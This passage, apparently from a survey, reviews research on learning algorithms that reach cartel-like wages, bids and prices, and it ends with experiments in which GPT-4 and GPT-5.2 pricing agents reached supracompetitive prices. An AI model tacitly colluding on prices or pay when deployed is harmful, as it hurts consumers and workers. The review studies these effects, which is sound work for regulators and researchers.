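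On the platform with private wages, an employer using a fixed pay rule can't carry out such a threat. Its program chooses its next wage using only its own last wage, so if it was paying 5.2 before the other employer's raise, it keeps paying 5.2 afterward. The employer that pays 12.4 keeps earning 1,549 for as long as the rival's rule stays the same. Two fixed rules of this kind can't both be best responses unless the employers pay the competitive wage. Yet wages fell just as far on this platform as on the one with public wages.

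A rival could still react to a raise by learning from its own lower profit. With replay off, a drop in profit from 1,290 to 397 immediately lowers the program's estimate of the value of paying 5.2, and a few such periods might lead it to try a higher wage. With replay on, each bad period is one record among 100,000 and changes the estimate much more slowly. So switching replay off might make rivals react faster to a raise, which would help hold wages down. This could count as enforcement under Tran and Yu's broad definition, but probably not under Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's stricter one, because the program has no rule for responding to a raise and only revises its estimates when its profit falls.

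An experiment would distinguish between these possibilities by forcing one employer to pay 12.4 for many periods, once while its rival keeps learning and once with the rival's rule frozen. If the raise increases that employer's profit in both cases, wages are low because the employers failed to discover this.

Two facts suggest that programs without replay can learn. They find the most profitable wage when jobs differ so much that the employers don't compete. And an employer picking at random from the 28 wages would pay 12.8 on average, an index of 0.47, so programs that had learned nothing would end up far above 5.2. Something in the way the programs learn moves their wages towards the cartel wage, and this seems to happen only when each program faces a rival that is also learning. The results from the platform with private wages make it unlikely that a learned threat is the cause. The evidence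 so far shows a cartel-like outcome, but not that the programs enforce it.

### Which past periods a program replays

*Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay* (Han, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that replay protects workers by itself, and so that a regulator could simply check for it, though the agents in the paper set selling prices. Han uses the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 possible prices, and changes which past periods the programs draw from memory.

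Each program counts how often its rival earned more after it chose a given price in a given situation. It ranks its stored periods by that count and draws them for training with probability proportional to e^(λ × rank). At λ = 0, all periods are equally likely, as in ordinary replay. A positive λ makes the program train more on choices that tended to leave it behind its rival, and a negative λ makes it train more on choices after which it did well. Han interprets a positive λ as tolerance of being outperformed, and suggests that sellers need some tolerance to keep prices high while their rivals still occasionally undercut them.

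Deep Q-networks with ordinary replay moved among several prices near the competitive one, which agrees with the wage simulations. With a sufficiently large positive λ, their profits approached the cartel level, and they settled in nearly half the time. So programs that use replay can produce either outcome, depending on which experiences they replay.

At λ = 5, one of the values Han used, a period is about 148 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just below it. The program then trains repeatedly on a handful of records, which is fairly similar to having no replay. Some of the price increase may therefore come from the loss of variety, as in the wage simulations, rather than from tolerance of underperformance. But the loss of variety can't explain all of the increase, because a negative λ also narrows the sample and did not raise prices.

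Han ran the same experiment with ordinary Q-learning tables. Two sellers with λ = 0.02 reached an average profit index of 0.83. Three sellers reached only 0.05 with the same λ, but 0.55 with λ = 0.1. Six sellers reached 0.47 with λ = 0.2. Dawid and colleagues found that cartel-like wages disappeared with four or five employers, but Han's result with six sellers suggests that a different training method could restore such outcomes in larger markets.

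Programs that Han had trained in separate markets also charged high prices when paired with each other. They seem more robust than the programs of Calvano and colleagues, whose profits fell sharply with new partners. A less alarming explanation is that Han's programs charge a high price whatever a rival does. Prices would then stay high among similar programs, but any seller could take their customers by undercutting them. Han did not test how the programs respond to a forced price cut, so either explanation could be true.

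An employer would also struggle to copy this method. The ranking requires each firm to know its rivals' profits every period, which Han justifies by citing public companies' earnings reports. But those reports are quarterly and cover the whole firm, so a program couldn't use them to work out whether yesterday's wage for one kind of task was more profitable than a rival's.

### Platforms that set fares and drivers' pay

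*Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (Koirala and Laine, 2024) simulates two ride-hailing platforms that each set both a fare per mile for passengers and a wage per mile for drivers. Drivers then choose a platform, and passengers choose a platform or public transport. Higher wages attract drivers to a platform, and having more drivers shortens waits, which attracts passengers.

Under perfect competition in this model, the platforms pass the whole fare on to drivers and make no profit. They can collude on both fares and pay, or on pay alone by giving drivers the bare minimum. Koirala and Laine expect collusion on pay alone, because low pay raises profits the most. They also consider it more stable and less likely to arouse suspicion. If they are right, an authority that watches only fares would miss the collusion.

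The programs in this simulation learn by PPO, the method for which Deng and colleagues got the opposite result from Frick with selling prices. Koirala and Laine kept the algorithm's settings constant and varied the market, particularly how quickly passengers and drivers adjust to new fares and pay. Some markets ended in competition and others in collusion. Dawid and colleagues kept the market the same in their labour platform, and a setting in the software decided the outcome. Together, the two studies imply that inspecting the software alone won't reveal whether it will hold down pay in a particular market.

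Both models also make low pay easier to sustain than it would be in most labour markets, because workers have so few alternatives. In the citywide version of the ride-hailing model, drivers have to work for one of the two platforms. Real drivers can find another job or stay at home, which limits how little even a perfect cartel could pay them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) studies two Q-learning platforms that charge fees to buyers and sellers but pay no wages. Collusion was stronger than in the one-sided market studied by Calvano and colleagues, and it increased when users benefited more from one another's presence on a platform. If something similar holds for ride-hailing, the link between the number of drivers and waiting times could make collusion worse.

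That inference calls for caution. Chica and colleagues let their programs choose only among fees from slightly outside the competitive level to slightly outside the cartel level, so even random choices would average halfway between the two. They also found high fees when the programs gave very little weight to future profit, and they count this as evidence that tacit collusion is feasible where traditional theory rules it out. But a firm that barely values the future has no reason to fear a rival's retaliation, and the programs of Calvano and colleagues set roughly competitive prices in that case. High fees among such programs more likely mean that they haven't learned to undercut each other.

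## Simulated bidders in auctions and procurement

Wages on the simulated labour platform fell even when the employers could not see each other's pay. Bidders in an auction often can't see each other's bids either, and a loser may learn only that it lost. Most simulations of learning bidders use one of two formats. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. It profits only if it bids less than the item is worth to it, so it has to guess how low it can bid and still win. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding the item's full value is safe because the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays.

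### Two bidders for an item worth 1

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and ties were broken at random. They kept no record of earlier auctions, so each program's table had 19 entries, one per bid.

The competitive benchmark is a bid of 0.95 from both programs in either format, and the cartel benchmark is 0.05. The programs settled on 0.95 in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions the seller's average revenue was only 0.24, which gives a collusion index of (0.24 − 0.95)/(0.05 − 0.95) = 0.79. Learning time is less of an objection here than it was for shops because, as Banchio and Skrzypacz note, some online advertisers compete in many thousands of auctions a day. At 10,000 a day, a million auctions take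 100 days.

The standard theory of repeated games doesn't predict this gap. If bidders could see each other's bids and threaten to bid 0.95 for good after any deviation, they could sustain bids of 0.05 at a discount factor of at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. These programs can't carry out such threats because they don't store rivals' past bids.

### How bids drift down and stay low

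The explanation that Banchio and Skrzypacz favour depends on what a bidder earns when the two bids differ. The table shows bidder A's average profit per auction against its rival, B. A losing bidder earns nothing.

| A bids | B bids | A's profit, first-price | A's profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
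| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Suppose both programs have been bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in the simulation, each table values that bid at 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. The bids can then move up and back down as follows:

1. A happens to try 0.35 and earns 0.65. After a few such tries, its entry for 0.35 overtakes the one for 0.30, and A switches.
2. B now loses every auction at 0.30. Its entry for that bid sinks until B starts trying others, and at 0.35 it wins half the time again.
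3. With both at 0.35, each earns 0.325, and A's entry for 0.35 falls towards 32.5. Its entry for 0.30 is still near 35, because the program updates only the bid it has just made.
4. A goes back to 0.30. It loses while B stays at 0.35, but B is also growing dissatisfied with 0.35, and sooner or later both try 0.30 at about the same time. They earn 0.35 each again, which confirms the old estimate.

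First-price auctions also give the programs a reason to lower high bids. If both programs bid 0.95 and B then drops to 0.30, A can raise its profit from 0.05 to 0.65 by lowering its own bid to 0.35. In a second-price auction, A earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and B soon learns that only a high bid wins.

Banchio and Skrzypacz offer this explanation as an intuition and ran further simulations to rule out alternatives. The gap between auction formats remained when programs could experiment only with neighbouring bids, and when both started at a low bid. When they artificially biased the programs towards low bids, bids in second-price auctions also ended below the competitive level.

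The bids did not fall all the way to 0.05, apparently because such a low bid almost never wins while the rival is still experimenting. Letting the programs bid below zero, which amounts to staying out of the auction, made them settle on 0.05 more often.

These low bids resemble a cartel's, but they probably aren't enforced collusion. A bidder facing a rival fixed at 0.30 could bid 0.35 and nearly double its profit. When the programs never stopped experimenting, over 100 million auctions, they kept moving among several pairs of low bids without settling on one. A rival that is outbid only revises its own estimates, as on the labour platform with private wages.

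### Telling bidders what would have won

Step 3 depends on an outdated estimate. A's entry for 0.30 is still nearly 35, although a bid of 0.30 would now lose to B's 0.35. If the auctioneer reveals the lowest bid that would have won, A can calculate what every bid on its list would have earned and update all 19 entries after each auction. The entry for 0.30 then falls as A's chances of winning with that bid fall.

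With this change, bids in the first-price auction rose to about 0.90. They stopped there because the next allowed bid was 0.95, and a bidder earns 0.05 on average whether it shares the win at 0.90 or wins alone at 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

They also warn that a program that remembers recent bids could use the same information to monitor a rival or learn to take turns winning. Their programs had no such memory, so the simulation covers only the benefit of disclosure.

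### Suppliers bidding for a contract

In a procurement auction, suppliers name a price and the lowest one wins. *Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) reduces each supplier's choice to a fair price or a collusive price. In the 2025 version of the paper, the collusive price is 30 percent higher than the fair one.

Two equal suppliers bid for a contract with a fair price of 100. If both bid 100, each wins half the time and earns 50 on average. If both bid 130, each earns 65 on average. If one bids 100 and the other 130, the lower bidder earns 100 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each supplier earns more by bidding 100 whichever price its rival bids, yet both would earn more if both bid 130.

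Five types of program each bid in 100 auctions, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table shows how often equal suppliers all made the same bid.

| Algorithm | Two suppliers, all fair | Two suppliers, all high | Five suppliers, all fair | Five suppliers, all high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 41% | 1% |
| ε-greedy | 70% | 3% | 35% | 1% |
| PPO variant | 52% | 10% | 24% | 1% |
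| DQN variant | 37% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| Upper confidence bound | 40% | 58% | 34% | 43% |

Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists tacit coordination. The exception is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to each bid's average payoff and picks the bid with the highest total. The bonus is larger for bids it has rarely tried. UCB makes no random choices, so identical programs that start together and earn the same payoffs keep making the same choice. Each earns 65 when all bid high and 50 when all bid low, and they almost never discover that a lone low bidder would earn 100. The other programs choose partly at random, so they do discover this.

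Pairs of UCB programs made fair bids 40 percent of the time, probably because their training was short. By the algorithm's formula, two programs that always matched each other would bid high nearly nine times in ten after 10,000 auctions. The pattern broke down when suppliers were both more numerous and unequal. With five suppliers of different strengths, and so different payoffs, UCB programs all bid high only 8 percent of the time.

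Some of the other results are weaker evidence of resistance to collusion than they appear. Two programs choosing at random would both bid fair 25 percent of the time and both bid high 25 percent of the time, and the DQN variant's results were close to that. A hundred auctions may have been too few for it to learn anything, although a real supplier might not bid in many more.

The payoffs also count the whole bid as profit. If fulfilling the contract cost 90, two suppliers would earn 5 each at the fair price of 100 and 20 each at the high price of 130. A supplier that alone bid 100 would earn only 10, so nobody would undercut from 130 to 100. A real supplier would bid 129 instead, but the game doesn't allow that.

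### Generators bidding into a power grid

Wholesale electricity markets are repeated procurement auctions with few suppliers. Generators offer power at a price, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand without overloading the lines. Each generator receives the market price at its location instead of its own bid. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts, whose bids were set by learning programs. The programs trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 markets, which differed in demand (66, 85 or 96 megawatts), in the generators' costs and in whether the lines had limits.

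Without limits on transmission lines, prices were only modestly higher than if every generator had bid its cost. With limits, markups were much larger and rose with demand. A congested line can leave an area dependent on one generator, which can then charge more without help from its rivals. Comparing prices with cost instead of with the competitive benchmark can therefore overstate collusion.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then picked the three markets that looked most informative, all with line limits, and forced one generator to bid for short-run profit. In the two low-demand markets, rivals cut their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and then went back to their old bids. In the medium-demand market, rivals did not respond this way, and the deviator kept its gain.

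Retraining the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit did not consistently lower bids, but the punishments disappeared in the low-demand markets. So the original programs had learned something close to enforced collusion, although much of the high price came from the grid.

During training, the part of each program that evaluates bids could use joint information about the market, which competing firms would not normally share. So programs that train entirely separately might not learn the same punishments.

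### Why the results disagree

The gap between auction formats that Banchio and Skrzypacz found looks less general once other algorithms are included. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) compared several algorithms in auctions that sell to the highest bidder, with two or four bidders. Rawat uses the term "bid suppression" and does not try to establish whether low bids are collusive.

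| Study | Algorithm | First-price revenue relative to second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | Q-learning, fixed values | −75% |
| Rawat | Q-learning, fixed values | +1% |
| Rawat | Q-learning, varying values | −11% |
| Rawat | LinUCB (a relative of UCB) | −19% |
| Rawat | Thompson sampling | −9% |
| Rawat | Budget pacing, two versions | +9% and +29% |

The studies in the top two rows use the same basic algorithm and the same item worth 1, yet Rawat's average revenues were 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions. One likely reason for the different results is how much the programs experiment. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs start with a 2.5 percent chance of a random bid, which falls so fast that each makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions, though high starting estimates also make them try different bids early on. Rawat's programs start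 by bidding almost entirely at random and are still experimenting tens of thousands of auctions later. Bichler and colleagues report that enough random exploration also removes collusion among Q-learning programs that set selling prices.

That can't be the whole explanation, because low bids survived in Banchio and Skrzypacz's 100-million-auction test, where the bidders never stopped experimenting a little. The bidders' patience matters too. Raising their discount factor from 0 to 0.95 reduced the seller's revenue by about 0.09 per auction in Rawat's study, and Banchio and Skrzypacz used 0.99. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also links the low first-price revenue to specific implementations of identical Q-learning bidders. Fish and colleagues have tested language models in the same two-bidder auction.

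According to Rawat, real advertising software mostly paces a budget instead. It bids a fraction of what an ad is worth and lowers that fraction when spending runs ahead of plan. Tight budgets then hold bids down even without collusion, and first-price auctions brought in more revenue than second-price ones. An advertising exchange that changed format because of the Q-learning result could therefore lose money.

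The benefit of feedback is also less certain than the 2022 simulation suggests. In Rawat's simulations, auctions brought in about 0.07 less revenue on average when the programs updated every bid after each auction than when they updated only the bid they had made. Revenue was also slightly lower in first-price auctions alone. Rawat varied ten settings at once, so this average includes many markets unlike Banchio and Skrzypacz's, but it suggests that revealing the winning bid does not guarantee competitive bidding.

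The number of bidders had the largest effect on revenue in all four of Rawat's experiments without budgets. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 percent of its average in the fixed-value market. Competitive bids there are about the same with two bidders as with four, so the increase means low bids became less common. In the markets with varying values, part of the increase would have occurred even with competitive bidding. If each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, competitive revenue rises from 1/3 with two bidders to 3/5 with four, because the two highest values tend to be higher among four bidders than among two.

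Adding bidders also does less to curb collusion when the bidders are patient or run identical software. A third bidder made low bids harder to sustain in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, but low bids returned when the bidders' discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.999. Five equal suppliers running the same UCB program still all bid the high price in 43 percent of auctions.

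## Theory of why learning rules do or do not reach cartel-like outcomes

Changing one setting in a program can turn competition into something close to a cartel, so simulations alone are a poor guide to how a new program will behave. Theorists try to work out which features of a learning rule matter. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, mentions that programs can arrive at high prices by learning tit-for-tat or by making statistical mistakes. A firm can also commit to a rule that gives its rivals a reason to charge more.

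### Foresight makes punishment learnable

Punishment can teach a program not to cut prices only if the program's estimates include future profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) studies a broad class of programs that judge a price only by its immediate profit. It shows that, in the kind of two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, these programs end up near the competitive price even if they learn separately for every combination of past prices. The result does not apply to Q-learning, because its estimates include the losses that follow a price cut as well as the immediate gain.

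Programs can learn to collude without seeing a rival's choices directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning programs in a market where a low price could result from either a rival's deviation or weak demand. The programs learned to respond to low prices with price wars that were harsh at first and then faded, even when weak demand was the cause.

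None of this shows which of the many enforceable outcomes the programs will learn. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studies programs that choose how much each of two firms produces, with the price depending on total output. The programs keep experimenting, so each disturbs the other, and they can settle only where these disturbances die out. Suppose one firm changes its output by 1, and each response is 0.8 times the change before it. The responses shrink from 0.8 to 0.64 and so on, and both firms soon return to where they were. If each response is instead 1.2 times the previous change, the responses grow from 1.2 to 1.44 and so on, and the firms drift away.

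The size of the response depends on what the programs track. If they record only whether the last price was above or below a fixed cutoff, they can learn the competitive outcome. Possnig also constructs a two-state record that switches after every low price and stays the same after every high one. In some markets, patient programs with this record never learn the competitive outcome, but they may learn to restrict output in one state and flood the market in the other. This pattern resembles the win-stay lose-shift rule that Werner's best pricing program learned. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the analysis to price competition, where the outcome again depends on what the programs monitor and on market conditions.

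Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, get a stronger result from a different learning rule. Each firm acts on a belief about its rivals' strategies, tests that belief against what it observes, and replaces the belief if it fails the test. A firm sometimes replaces a belief that passed, but less often the more profit it expects. If the probability of this is 0.01^V, where V is expected profit, a firm expecting a profit of 1 replaces its belief after 1 percent of passed tests, and a firm expecting 2 does so after 0.01 percent. Since the least profitable firm is the most likely to upset an arrangement, the arrangements that last are those in which the least profitable firm earns the most.

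With enough patience, memory and accurate monitoring, every lasting arrangement in the output-setting market gives each firm more than its competitive profit. Longer memory never lowers the profit the rule selects, apart from small approximation errors. But the result applies to firms that rarely experiment when they are doing well, and it holds only in the limit as the frequency of these experiments approaches zero. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes a route to cooperation that doesn't need experiments to fade out.

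### Estimates that move together

Programs can also settle on low wages without any threat. Suppose the two employers competing for 100 workers can pay only 20 or 24. Each one's profit per period is:

| | Rival pays 20 | Rival pays 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer pays 20 | 500 | 0 |
| Employer pays 24 | 600 | 300 |

Like the procurement game, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and here cooperating means paying 20. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) prove in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that simple learning programs with no memory of past play can cooperate in such a game. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling, and it closely resembles how bids drifted down in simulated first-price auctions.

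While both employers pay 20, a program that occasionally tries 24 earns 600, so eventually one program switches to 24 and the other soon follows. Each then earns 300, and their estimates for 24 drop quickly while those for 20 stay near 500. Both return to 20 at nearly the same time, before either has properly learned that paying 20 against 24 earns nothing. Applied to this table, Banchio and Mantegazza's equations imply that two identical programs that ignore future earnings and choose at random a tenth of the time can settle into a pattern in which 20 is the preferred wage about 96 percent of the time.

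More experimentation prevents the cartel-like outcome, but it may take a lot. In the paper's main example, two programs each hold 2 dollars and decide whether to put them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. If both programs start with the same estimates, they are certain to learn the selfish choice, keeping the money, only if they choose at random in at least a share 1 − √((2 − g)/g) of periods. For g = 1.8 that share is two-thirds, while studies of this kind usually use 10 percent or less.

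The underlying problem is that a program learns faster about the action it prefers than about the others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that learns about all actions at the same speed finds the dominant one, which earns more whatever the rival does. A program can learn this way without extra experiments if it can calculate what the other actions would have earned, as bidders could when the auctioneer revealed the lowest winning bid. The employers' estimates for 20 would then collapse as soon as both paid 24, and neither would return to 20.

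Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) had already found this effect in simulations of two sellers with a unit cost of 2 and 100 possible prices up to 10. Programs that updated their estimate of only the price they had just charged ended above the competitive level. Programs that updated their estimates of all 100 prices, holding the rival's price fixed, competed. Banchio and Mantegazza's proof covers this market and implies that the second kind of program ends at a price of 2.03 or 2.13, the market's two competitive equilibria. To update its estimate of every wage in this way, an employer would need to know how many workers each wage would have attracted. The proof covers only programs that don't react to past prices, so it doesn't rule out programs learning to punish rivals.

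### Experiments that coincide

Firms can also misjudge how customers respond to price because they happen to experiment at the same time. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 2.5 − p + 0.4q units, where p is its own price and q its rival's. The competitive price is 1.56 and the cartel price is 2.08. A seller that raises its price by 0.1 sells 0.1 fewer units if its rival's price doesn't change, but only 0.06 fewer if the rival makes the same increase. If the two prices often move together, a seller that ignores its rival's price will underestimate how much customers care about price, and will charge more.

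Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, use this market in their simulations and call sellers that ignore rivals' prices oblivious. Let r be the average change in the rival's price that accompanies a change of 1 in the seller's own. If both sellers are oblivious and r is constant, their equations put the long-run price at 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4r):

| r | Long-run price | Price index |
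|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 1 |

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found high prices of this kind in simulations with the UCB algorithm. Copies of UCB can end up trying the same prices at the same time, as in the procurement game. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that this result depends on revenue having little random variation, presumably because more variation would lead the copies to try different prices. In that paper's experiments, prices quickly fell to the competitive level when sellers used different algorithms.

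*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) proves that whether two programs learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how randomly they choose. Each program receives data only on its own profits and has no information that a rival exists. Two identical programs that make no random choices always end up cooperating. Two programs that keep choosing at random with a fixed probability never end up cooperating in the long run. If the randomness fades, either outcome is possible, depending on chance. The result depends on how often the two programs' choices match. For the employers who pay 20 or 24, the lower wage yields a higher average profit when the choices match more than 75 percent of the time. At exactly 75 percent, paying 20 earns 0.75 × 500 = 375 on average, and paying 24 earns 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 600 = 375.

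This seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose programs cooperate although they never stop experimenting. The results probably differ because Douglas and colleagues' programs value an action by its average profit over all past periods, while Q-learning gives recent periods more weight. With a plain average, each trial of a rarely used action changes its estimate more than a trial of a common one does. Over time the program therefore learns about all actions at a similar speed, which is Banchio and Mantegazza's condition for competition. But constant experimentation is costly, so a firm has a reason to prefer a program whose randomness fades.

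Wu and Zeevi ask whether firms would choose to be oblivious, meaning that they ignore their rival's price when estimating demand. When two oblivious sellers gradually stop experimenting with prices, they can end up at any of a range of prices. In simulations, most pairs with identical experiment schedules ended above the competitive price, while pairs with different schedules ended close to it. Sellers that never stop experimenting also end up around the competitive price, but the experiments cost them money. A seller that includes its rival's price in its estimates learns the true demand, earns the competitive profit, and does better than an oblivious rival.

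Wu and Zeevi conclude that firms would choose to be informed and that prices would then be competitive. Their conclusion depends on how they expect two oblivious sellers to behave. If both sellers reduced their experimentation on the same schedule, both could earn more than under competition. Wu and Zeevi argue that this would not last, because each seller could gain an advantage by experimenting more than the other.

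### High prices that come and go

Sellers that do watch each other's prices can make a similar mistake. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two sellers that care only about current profit. Each estimates how its rival's price moves with its own. Both prices contain small random shocks, which are independent but sometimes move together by chance. When that happens, each seller infers that its rival follows its price, and that it would lose few customers by raising it. Both then raise their prices, and each takes the other's increase as further evidence that its rival follows.

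A seller that expects its rival to match every price change one for one charges the cartel price, just as an oblivious seller does when r is 1. Once prices are near that level, they stop rising, the correlation disappears, and independent shocks bring them back down. The price record looks like a cartel interrupted by price wars, although neither seller has threatened or punished the other. Cho and Williams conclude that joint price increases are not evidence of collusion without other support, such as inside information about the algorithms. In their model, these episodes are rare when sellers adjust their estimates slowly, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows.

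### Rules that rivals can predict

If a firm has committed to a pricing rule, its rivals may be right to expect it to follow their prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that prices can rise when firms differ in how often they change prices or in their ability to commit. For example, under the demand formula above, suppose one seller's software always responds with its most profitable price, 1.25 + 0.2 × the rival's price. The slower rival knows that the software will partly follow any increase, so its best price is 1.63, and the software then charges 1.58. Both prices are slightly above the competitive price of 1.56, and both sellers earn more.

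The effect is much larger if the fast seller's rule is to match the slow seller's price, because the slow seller's best choice is then the cartel price of 2.08. But this works only if the fast seller can't easily rewrite its rule, because once the slow seller charges 2.08, the fast seller could raise its profit from 2.60 to 2.78 by charging 1.67.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) treats the choice of algorithm as a game. It describes an equilibrium in which neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm, prices are within a constant factor of the monopoly price, and neither algorithm uses threats. Brown and MacKay recommend banning software that sets prices in response to competitors' prices. Results from Douglas and colleagues suggest that this ban would not be enough, since their programs cooperate without seeing a rival's price.

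### Low regret and competitive wages

Some learning rules provably end near the competitive benchmark. Many of the proofs use regret, which compares a firm's actual profit with what the best single action would have earned:

Regret = profit from the best fixed wage − actual profit

The calculation holds the rival's past wages fixed. If both employers in the table pay 20 for ten periods, each earns 5,000. Either one would have earned 6,000 by paying 24 throughout, so its regret is 1,000, or 100 per period. Under a no-regret rule, regret per period shrinks to zero or below over time. An employer using such a rule can't keep paying 20 in this example.

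When firms have more wages to choose from, low regret no longer guarantees competition. Suppose the employers can pay any wage. Over eight periods, both pay 27.5 four times, 25 twice, 20 once and 10 once, always matching each other. Each earns 4 × 125 + 2 × 250 + 500 + 1,000 = 2,500. Any fixed wage would have earned less than 2,000. For example, a wage of 20.01 would have earned 1,998, because it would have attracted workers only in the two periods when the rival paid 20 or less. Regret is therefore negative, even though pay averages 23.75, below the competitive wage of 30.

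Nisan and Zerah prove a similar result for selling prices. Some no-regret algorithms reach arbitrarily high prices against each other in a market where every customer has to buy. But when Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret algorithms in the two-seller market, both converged to the competitive price.

These standard algorithms are mean-based. They stop using any action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another's. Such a program would soon abandon the eight-period pattern. Paying 10 throughout would have earned 1,000, about half of what paying 27.51 would have earned, so the program stops paying 10. Once both employers have dropped that wage, paying 20 looks even worse, and they drop it too. So wages climb towards 30. For selling prices, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that mean-based programs reach the competitive price or one close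 to it under three standard kinds of demand.

Nisan and Zerah extend the guarantee to any program that learns to avoid an action that has almost always earned less than one particular alternative. This larger class includes rules with low swap regret, a stricter measure of how much more the firm would have earned by replacing each wage with another whenever it was used. In the eight-period example, the firm would have earned 4,992 instead of 2,500 by paying 0.01 more each time, so its swap regret is almost 2,500. Swap regret therefore detects the low pay that ordinary regret does not.

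All these guarantees hold only if every firm uses such a rule. They also do not cover programs that can accept a lower profit today for a higher one later, as Q-learning can.

### From selling prices to wages

Spontaneous coupling requires data only on a program's own profit, so it could occur between employers that can't see each other's pay, but learned punishment requires some signal of what the rival pays. Wang and Wu's results and those in Possnig's 2024 paper concern firms that choose output. In a labor market, the closest counterpart to these firms is employers that choose how many people to hire.

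The models of coinciding experiments and recurrent episodes describe sellers, but the same mistake of ignoring the rival can do more harm in a labour market. On the platform that Dawid and colleagues simulated, neither employer loses workers if both wages fall together. Let r be the average change in the rival's wage when an employer changes its own by 1. If each employer ignores the other's pay, wages settle at 30 − 10.4/(1 − r). At r = 0 this gives the competitive wage of 19.6. At r = 0.5 it gives 9.2, an index of 0.72, compared with 0.43 for the sellers. The effect is weaker for sellers because they lose some customers altogether when they raise prices together. At r = 0.58, wages fall to the cartel level of 5.2. The calculation fits the conjecture that programs without experience replay cut pay because their wages were falling together.

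Commitment also has a larger effect here. If one employer's software always responds to a slower rival's wage with its own most profitable wage, the rival does best by paying 14.4, and the faster employer then pays 17.0.

Results that guarantee competition are harder to apply to other settings. Nisan and Zerah's general theorem covers any game with a finite number of actions, but they show that it leads to the competitive outcome in only one case, where two identical sellers face one type of demand. Dawid and colleagues' platform probably meets the conditions too, because when one employer raises its wage, its rival's most profitable wage rises by only half as much. Repeatedly ruling out unprofitable wages should therefore narrow the range of wages towards 19.6.

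## Experiments with language-model agents that set prices

These proofs all concern programs that follow a known rule for turning past profits into the next price or wage. A language model has no such rule, so researchers have to observe how it behaves in a market. It also has knowledge from its training, which bears on the objection that learning takes too long. Q-learning sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, while the language-model agents of Fish and colleagues had only 300, less than two weeks if prices change hourly. Like most of the simulations, these experiments concern selling prices, not wages or bids.

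### High prices within 300 periods

Fish and colleagues used the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. GPT-4, which had done best when they tested several models as monopolists, set the prices. The researchers measured prices and profits over the last 50 periods.

The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One version, the profit text, repeats the goal of long-run profit and warns against "actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales text, allows "risky or aggressive" experiments and mentions that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

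Prices ended above the competitive level with both texts. With the profit text, they were much higher, sometimes even above the cartel price, and the two sellers' combined profit came close to the maximum. The extra fact in the sales text doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers asked agents with the profit text, they also knew that undercutting increases sales.

The table gives averages for three of the experiments and the indices calculated from them. Profit is per seller per period, in a market scaled to 100 customers.

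| | Price | Price index | Profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales text | 1.69 | 0.48 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales text preferring early profit | 1.69 | 0.47 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit text | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.2 | 0.43 |
| Cartel benchmark | 1.92 | 1 | 33.8 | 1 |

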